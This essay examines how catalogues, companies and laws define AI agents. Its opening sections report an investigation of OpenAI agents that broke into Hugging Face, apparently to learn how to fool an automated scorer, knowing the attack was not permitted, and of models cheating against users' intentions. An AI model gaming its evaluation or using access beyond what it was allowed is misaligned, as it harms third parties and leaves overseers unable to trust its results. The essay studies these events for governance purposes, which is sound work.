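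METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had already worked out how to produce the answers when they attacked Hugging Face. The agents believed, apparently wrongly, that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Cotra says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she expected this too before she helped to investigate.

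The break-in alone fits either aim. The investigators could tell the two apart because they had the agents' messages and written reasoning, and because an agent that already has the answers has little reason to steal them. Another investigator's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that the most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn about the scorer. Some were looking for solutions to specific tasks or for shared computers and passwords. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

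METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks, so they weren't simply mistaken about what OpenAI wanted. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the same behaviour in METR's own tests a year earlier, where models cheated despite knowing that this went against users' intentions.

The evidence that each agent was pursuing its own score is weaker. Cotra describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. They may have cared about the group's success or been following requests. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This could explain some of the behaviour, but METR did not investigate it.

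One agent's behaviour came close to a natural version of the tests psychologists use to distinguish goals from habits in animals. The agent had organised much of the work on cheating, and hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ones running its exercise. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent pursuing a goal should respond this way when an action turns out not to help. However, its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have reached its limit.

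The investigation has other weaknesses. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but can't rule it out. Many of the attacking agents also stopped suddenly before they could submit their work, so nobody knows how they would have used what they learned.

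The incident shows that current agents can sustain a shared project for days and choose steps that fit a common aim, even when they recognise that the project is not permitted. It can't show that the same models would pursue that aim elsewhere. The 700 agents are also not 700 independent pieces of evidence, because most of them ran the same model and they were reading each other's messages.

### Goals, roles and habits

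A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that the agents had goals. Language models learn from text in which hackers form teams and look for ways around rules, so the agents might have been playing a role that the exercise suggested. They might also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Training might have given them a habit of persisting and cooperating regardless of what that achieved; about 95% of the agents in the attack ran a model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent".

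Many agents, usually those with impossible exercises, had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the others, which is evidence against the idea that messages alone explain the behaviour. Prompting could still explain why so many of them then chose the same target.

Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the exercise in a properly sealed simulation and changing one thing at a time. The table shows what the simplest form of each explanation would predict.

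| Change | An agent pursuing a passing score | What would suggest another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that the score no longer counts | Stops trying to cheat | It carries on, as a habit would |
| Describe an equally impossible task without any mention of hacking | Still looks for ways to cheat | It stops, as if it had been playing a hacker |
| Remove all messages from other agents | Looks for ways to cheat alone | It keeps to the task, as if the messages had prompted it |
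| Show that the target holds nothing about the scorer | Leaves the target alone | It attacks anyway, out of habit or because others ask it to |

Everitt and colleagues' discouraging prompt was a crude version of the first test. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse when told that its answer didn't matter, which suggests its effort wasn't purely habitual. But a model imitating a bored worker would also have done worse, so researchers would need to combine several tests. They could also train otherwise identical models with and without rewards for cooperation, and compare how often each joined an attack.

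A model that played the same role in every setting could pass all four tests. Calling this role-play would then hardly change predictions of its behavior. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that only imitates human goals could still be dangerous if it had superhuman abilities and even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation.

How to prevent another attack depends on what caused this one. If messages from other agents caused it, better isolation might be enough. If the cause was a habit or goal from training, an isolated agent might still look for ways to cheat, and developers would have to change the training. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate how training and deployment produced the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

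## How indexes, companies and laws draw the line

People who write catalogues, company guidance or laws can't run experiments like these on every product, so they have to decide which systems to cover based on facts they can look up or easily check, usually before anyone knows which systems will cause trouble. Any definition they choose will wrongly include some systems and miss others. Which of these mistakes they try harder to avoid depends largely on how much each would hurt them.

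### A catalogue that got shorter

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) catalogued the agents that companies and universities had released by the end of 2024. Casper and colleagues list the best-known definitions of an agent but "do not decide among these definitions or offer an alternative definition". Instead, they looked for systems that combine Chan and colleagues' four traits "to some significant degree".

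That phrase sets no threshold, so they required each system to have meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could hold an open-ended conversation, follow custom instructions and summarise web searches. They also left out language models without extra software, most development frameworks, and systems that did only one narrow job, such as proposing fixes for code. They admitted a few systems at their discretion, including OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released. The final list had 67 systems.

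The index excludes a chatbot that answers one message because it is no more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. It also excludes a thermostat, which falls far below that standard. It includes a language-model agent with tools if the agent can do many kinds of task and people can use it. But a standard based on one product quickly becomes outdated. A year later, the index had a category for chat applications with agentic tools, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent.

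Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) also decline to define the term in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, but they require every system to meet four criteria.

| Criterion | What a system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Do most of the work itself, relying on the user only for critical decisions |
| Goal complexity | Start from a high-level instruction and reliably make at least three tool calls by itself |
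| Environmental interaction | Choose its own tools and write to a computer, as well as read from it |
| Generality | Handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks |

A system must also be prominent, which means that it attracts public interest (at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), or that its developer is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to certain industry or safety groups. It must also be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without software engineering skills. Of 95 candidates, 30 passed.

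The index's autonomy criterion requires at least level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. They rated ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2, so it would fail. They rated a Waymo car at level 4, so it would meet this criterion, but it still wouldn't qualify for the index because it only drives.

Staufer and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid including too many systems. They recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, and a second person reviewed all 1,350 entries. Another online list has more than 600 "agentic" products, which would have required 27,000 entries. Leaving out a system by mistake is a smaller problem, because anyone can suggest it through a correction form. Missing information is also more significant when the list is short and the products are prominent. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, and only four of the 30 agents had safety evaluations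 specific to the agent.

These criteria suit a catalogue of products, but they would be a poor way to decide which systems to inspect. They exclude anything a company uses only internally, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them would not have qualified. The criteria also don't cover how a system responds when someone tries to stop it, though the index records whether each listed product has an emergency stop.

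### What counts as an AI system in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to "AI systems". Article 3(1) defines one as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and has explicit or implicit objectives. Such a system also "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual environments.

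Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), most of this definition excludes very little. Only a system under full manual control lacks autonomy. Adaptation is optional, because the Act uses the word "may". An objective can be implicit, so people can infer it from the system's behaviour, much as Dennett would. An electronic thermostat meets all of these conditions, because it runs unattended, behaves as if its objective were a warm room, and changes the room's temperature.

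The thermostat falls outside the definition only because of the word "infers". Recital 12, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". That describes the thermostat's two rules. The guidelines exclude a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, though they don't mention thermostats. A thermostat that learned a household's habits from data might therefore count as an AI system, while one that just averaged last week's settings probably would not.

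A chatbot is an AI system, since the guidelines list text from models like GPT among the outputs the definition covers. A language-model agent with tools normally is too. The guidelines say that "infers how" refers to the way people build a system, including by machine learning. Reinforcement learning counts, so the frozen game-playing policy is an AI system even if it never looks ahead. But the guidelines exclude a chess program that uses the minimax algorithm, which searches through future moves assuming both players will choose their best ones. Its programmers wrote the rules for judging positions, and it learns nothing from data.

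This is almost the reverse of the narrow view, under which the program that searches would matter more. The EU draws its line by how a system was created, which makes some sense for a law meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. If a trained model wrongly flags someone's bank transfer as fraud, the harm is the same whether or not the model planned anything. It matters more that nobody wrote the rule the model applied, so nobody can simply read the rule to find the mistake.

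The drawback is that the Act's definition excludes harmful software with hand-written rules, so it would not cover MCAS, which needed a regulator's approval anyway, or the booksellers' pricing programs, which needed no approval.

The line is also hard to apply. Some of the guidelines' examples seem to contradict each other:

- An early medical expert system, which draws conclusions from rules that doctors supplied, is inside. A database filter that applies a human-written rule is outside.
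- Search methods appear in the list of AI techniques, but the minimax chess program is outside.
- A learned model that estimates energy use from smart meters is inside. One that predicts traffic on a satellite network in order to allocate bandwidth is outside, partly because older methods do the job about as well.

Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary by lawyers, says the guidelines' examples "lack an obvious underlying logic". The title of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) indicates a similar conclusion. Both were responding to the version the Commission published in February 2025, before it adopted the final text that July. The guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission says in *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* that it will update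 them in light of practical experience.

This confusion harms companies less than they might fear. The European Commission says the "vast majority" of AI systems have no duties under the Act, because duties apply only to prohibited practices, high-risk uses and a few cases that call for transparency. Including a harmless system in the definition therefore adds little burden, whereas omitting a new technique could leave it outside the law. Recital 12 says the definition needs to be flexible enough to keep up with rapid technological change. The legislators seem to have worried most about defining AI too narrowly, and then added an exception so that ordinary software would not count as AI.

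### Agents under a law that doesn't define them

The EU AI Act does not define agents or treat them as a separate category. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions are enough to cover them. It informally describes an agent as something that processes input from its environment and takes actions that may affect that environment. This is nearly Russell and Norvig's definition, and a thermostat meets it. But the legal effect comes from the Act's definition of an AI system, which a thermostat doesn't meet.

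The European Commission says only that an agent will "typically" be an AI system, because people use the word "agent" for many different things. According to MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, the Commission's first statement on agents led people to ask whether they always qualify as AI systems.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, agree that most agents are AI systems under the EU AI Act, but they find that this status alone triggers few of the Act's duties. Most duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that can operate a web browser has many possible uses, from booking a restaurant to sorting university applications.

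It was unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk rules just by describing a harmless intended use. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and rules out high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if those documents suggest that such uses are still feasible and foreseeable.

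An agent that counts as high-risk has to meet standards written for other kinds of system, including a standard for accuracy. Accuracy is easy to check for an image classifier because someone can compare its labels with the right ones. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees liked, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and ended the month at a loss. When a later version ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Selling the cubes below cost was clearly a mistake, but it is hard to define accuracy for the whole job of running a shop.

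The Act is also based on the assumptions that a system's boundaries and risks stay fairly stable after release, and that the law can give each company involved a clear role. Both assumptions are harder to maintain for agents. The company that trains a model can't foresee every tool that others will connect to it, and the company using the agent may know little about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act fits agents badly and that policymakers need to change course soon. Defining "agent" in the Act would not solve these problems by itself, because they come from the Act's tests and its division of responsibility.

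### Guidance from Singapore

Singapore has published an official framework specifically for agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the digital ministry, MDDI, says the framework guides organisations on deploying agents responsibly. The latest version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the media and technology regulator, IMDA, says there is no consensus on what defines an agent. Its working description is that agents "usually possess some degree of independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" over several steps towards a goal the user sets.

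The framework covers only agents built on generative AI models, although it notes that other agents follow fixed rules. It therefore excludes thermostats. It presumably also excludes a chatbot that answers one message, since the chatbot doesn't act over several steps. The framework mainly addresses language-model agents with tools.

In a law, words like "usually" and "some degree" would let companies argue that their products were exceptions. They do less harm in guidance, which companies read to decide how to use a product safely. A company that follows the guidance unnecessarily wastes some time, but one that doesn't realise its new assistant can act might let it change a customer database without considering what could go wrong. IMDA seems to have most wanted to prevent the second mistake.

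Once a company knows that it has an agent, the definition matters less than the agent's action-space and autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and on whether it can change data or only read it. Autonomy depends on how much the agent's instructions leave open and how often a human has to approve its actions. IMDA also tells companies to consider whether they could reverse an action. By these measures, an assistant that drafts refunds for a manager to approve is much less worrying than one that sends the money itself, even if both use the same model.

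### How companies and researchers use the word

In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed works on governing agents and found no attribute that all of them share. Their table links 16 works to complex goals, 15 to autonomy, 14 each to adaptability and interaction with an environment, and 13 to learning. Only one work, by Bent, lists "temporal coherence", meaning that a system uses its memory to behave consistently over time. These counts are rough, because Raji and Bashir sometimes inferred an attribute that a work didn't explicitly name.

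Many of the works rely on Russell and Norvig's idea that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it depends on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it has perceived and learned. By this test, a thermostat that runs unattended for 20 years has no autonomy. The AI Act uses "autonomy" to mean independence from human control. The thermostat has that independence, but the Act excludes it because people wrote its rules. The textbook and the Act therefore reach similar results, though they define autonomy differently.

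Some of the legal scholars in the review start instead from the common law, where an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and owes them loyalty. The important questions are then who gave the system its authority and who has to pay for its mistakes. Lior, one of these scholars, would identify the principal as whoever supervises the system and can control it directly. How the system chooses its actions matters much less in this sense, so a document about liability and one about loss of control could both be right about "agents" while discussing different problems.

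Companies use the word even more loosely. Benthall and Clark, two researchers at the software company Monitaur, point out in *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) that "agentic AI" often just means a program that makes several calls to a language model. For example, an insurer's software might use one call to find the date on a claim, another to check the policy and a third to draft a letter. A salesperson could call this a team of three agents. Benthall and Clark compare this to dividing a program into subroutines, which doesn't give any of the parts a goal or a new responsibility. They call the industry's use of "agency" "far more prosaic and watered down" than the scientific one.

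They also discuss a definition from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which they note stands to benefit if more companies adopt agents. The definition requires a system to perceive, reason, act through other software and learn from feedback. Taken literally, this would exclude a language-model agent that never learns from its results. But a company has little reason to be that strict in its marketing, because calling a borderline product an agent may help sell it.

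Benthall and Clark propose what they call a realist definition, in which agentic AI is a way of delivering software that takes several steps inside a business's processes. The definition excludes a robot that explores the deep sea alone and collects unknown creatures. They want buyers to test whether a product works for them instead of relying on the general abilities of the model inside it. For example, if each step succeeds 90% of the time, a four-step task succeeds only about 66% of the time. This advice is useful to buyers, but safety researchers would probably also care about systems like the robot.

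None of the texts in the table below mentions a thermostat, so the entries in that column are inferred, as are the chatbot entries in the last two rows. The last column is a judgement based on each text's purpose.

| Text | Operative words | Thermostat | Chatbot that answers one message | Agent with tools | Mistake its authors most wanted to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI Agent Index | Four traits "to some significant degree" | No | No | Yes, if available and versatile | Listing ordinary chatbots |
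| Second AI Agent Index | At least three tool calls, write access and two other criteria | No | No | Yes, if prominent and general-purpose | Spreading the research over too many products |
| EU AI Act | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | No | Yes | Typically | Missing future techniques |
| IMDA | "independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" | No | No | Yes | A company overlooking that its product can act |
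| Benthall and Clark | Several steps inside a business's processes | No | No | Yes, if a business uses it that way | Buyers trusting a label or a model's general abilities |

### Naming the properties instead

All five texts exclude the thermostat, but for different reasons, and several rely on narrower properties such as write access. Rule-makers could therefore drop the word "agent" and name the dangerous properties directly. The EU already does this in places, and a company can follow those provisions without deciding whether its product is an agent. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is classed as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Companies that follow the voluntary code of practice for such models must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and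 harmful manipulation. They must also test the models with the tools and software that would turn them into agents.

A rule could require any program that can make payments or delete records without human approval to have a spending limit and keep a log. It would cover a language-model agent that pays invoices, but not a thermostat or a chatbot. A company could not avoid the rule by calling its product an assistant, and the insurer's three "agents" would be exempt if they only read files and drafted letters. A similar rule for aircraft software that can move a control surface without the pilots' approval would have covered MCAS.

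But the payment rule would also cover a script that deletes old backups every night. The rule could exempt the script by covering only programs that work from high-level instructions, which is close to one of Staufer and colleagues' criteria for agency. After a few such changes, the rule would define "agent" without using the word, though other rules could still use a different list of criteria, which is an advantage.

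Precise thresholds are also easy to design around. If a law covered programs that make three or more tool calls by themselves, a company could make its product stop after two calls and start a new run from saved notes. This matters less for an index, because a company that avoids being listed escapes only some publicity.

The properties may also be split between different companies' products, as when one company supplies a predictor and another runs it in a loop. Rules then have to assign responsibility for the combination. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the recent amendments to the AI Act deal with part of this problem. Someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider generally has to help by supplying documents, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing.

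Dropping the word "agent" completely would make it harder for researchers to find information, connect related work and compare incidents. Raji and Bashir located their 21 works by searching for phrases like "agentic AI governance". That search was still imperfect, because they removed 552 papers on physical autonomous devices, including self-driving cars, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the Waymo car some of their highest scores. It therefore seems sensible to keep "agent" as a label for catalogues and searches, but to name properties in rules that impose duties.

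The hardest problem is that some properties are much easier to check than others. An inspector can learn from a program's permissions whether it can delete files, and from its settings whether a human must approve each deletion, but has no comparable way to find out whether a system foresees being switched off and chooses its actions accordingly. People who write rules may be tempted to name only what they can check and leave out the property on which the instrumental convergence argument depends. The code of practice avoids this by naming loss of control as a risk and requiring companies to assess how their models might cause it. This gives companies considerable say over what counts as evidence, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such discretion could weaken the limits on agents.
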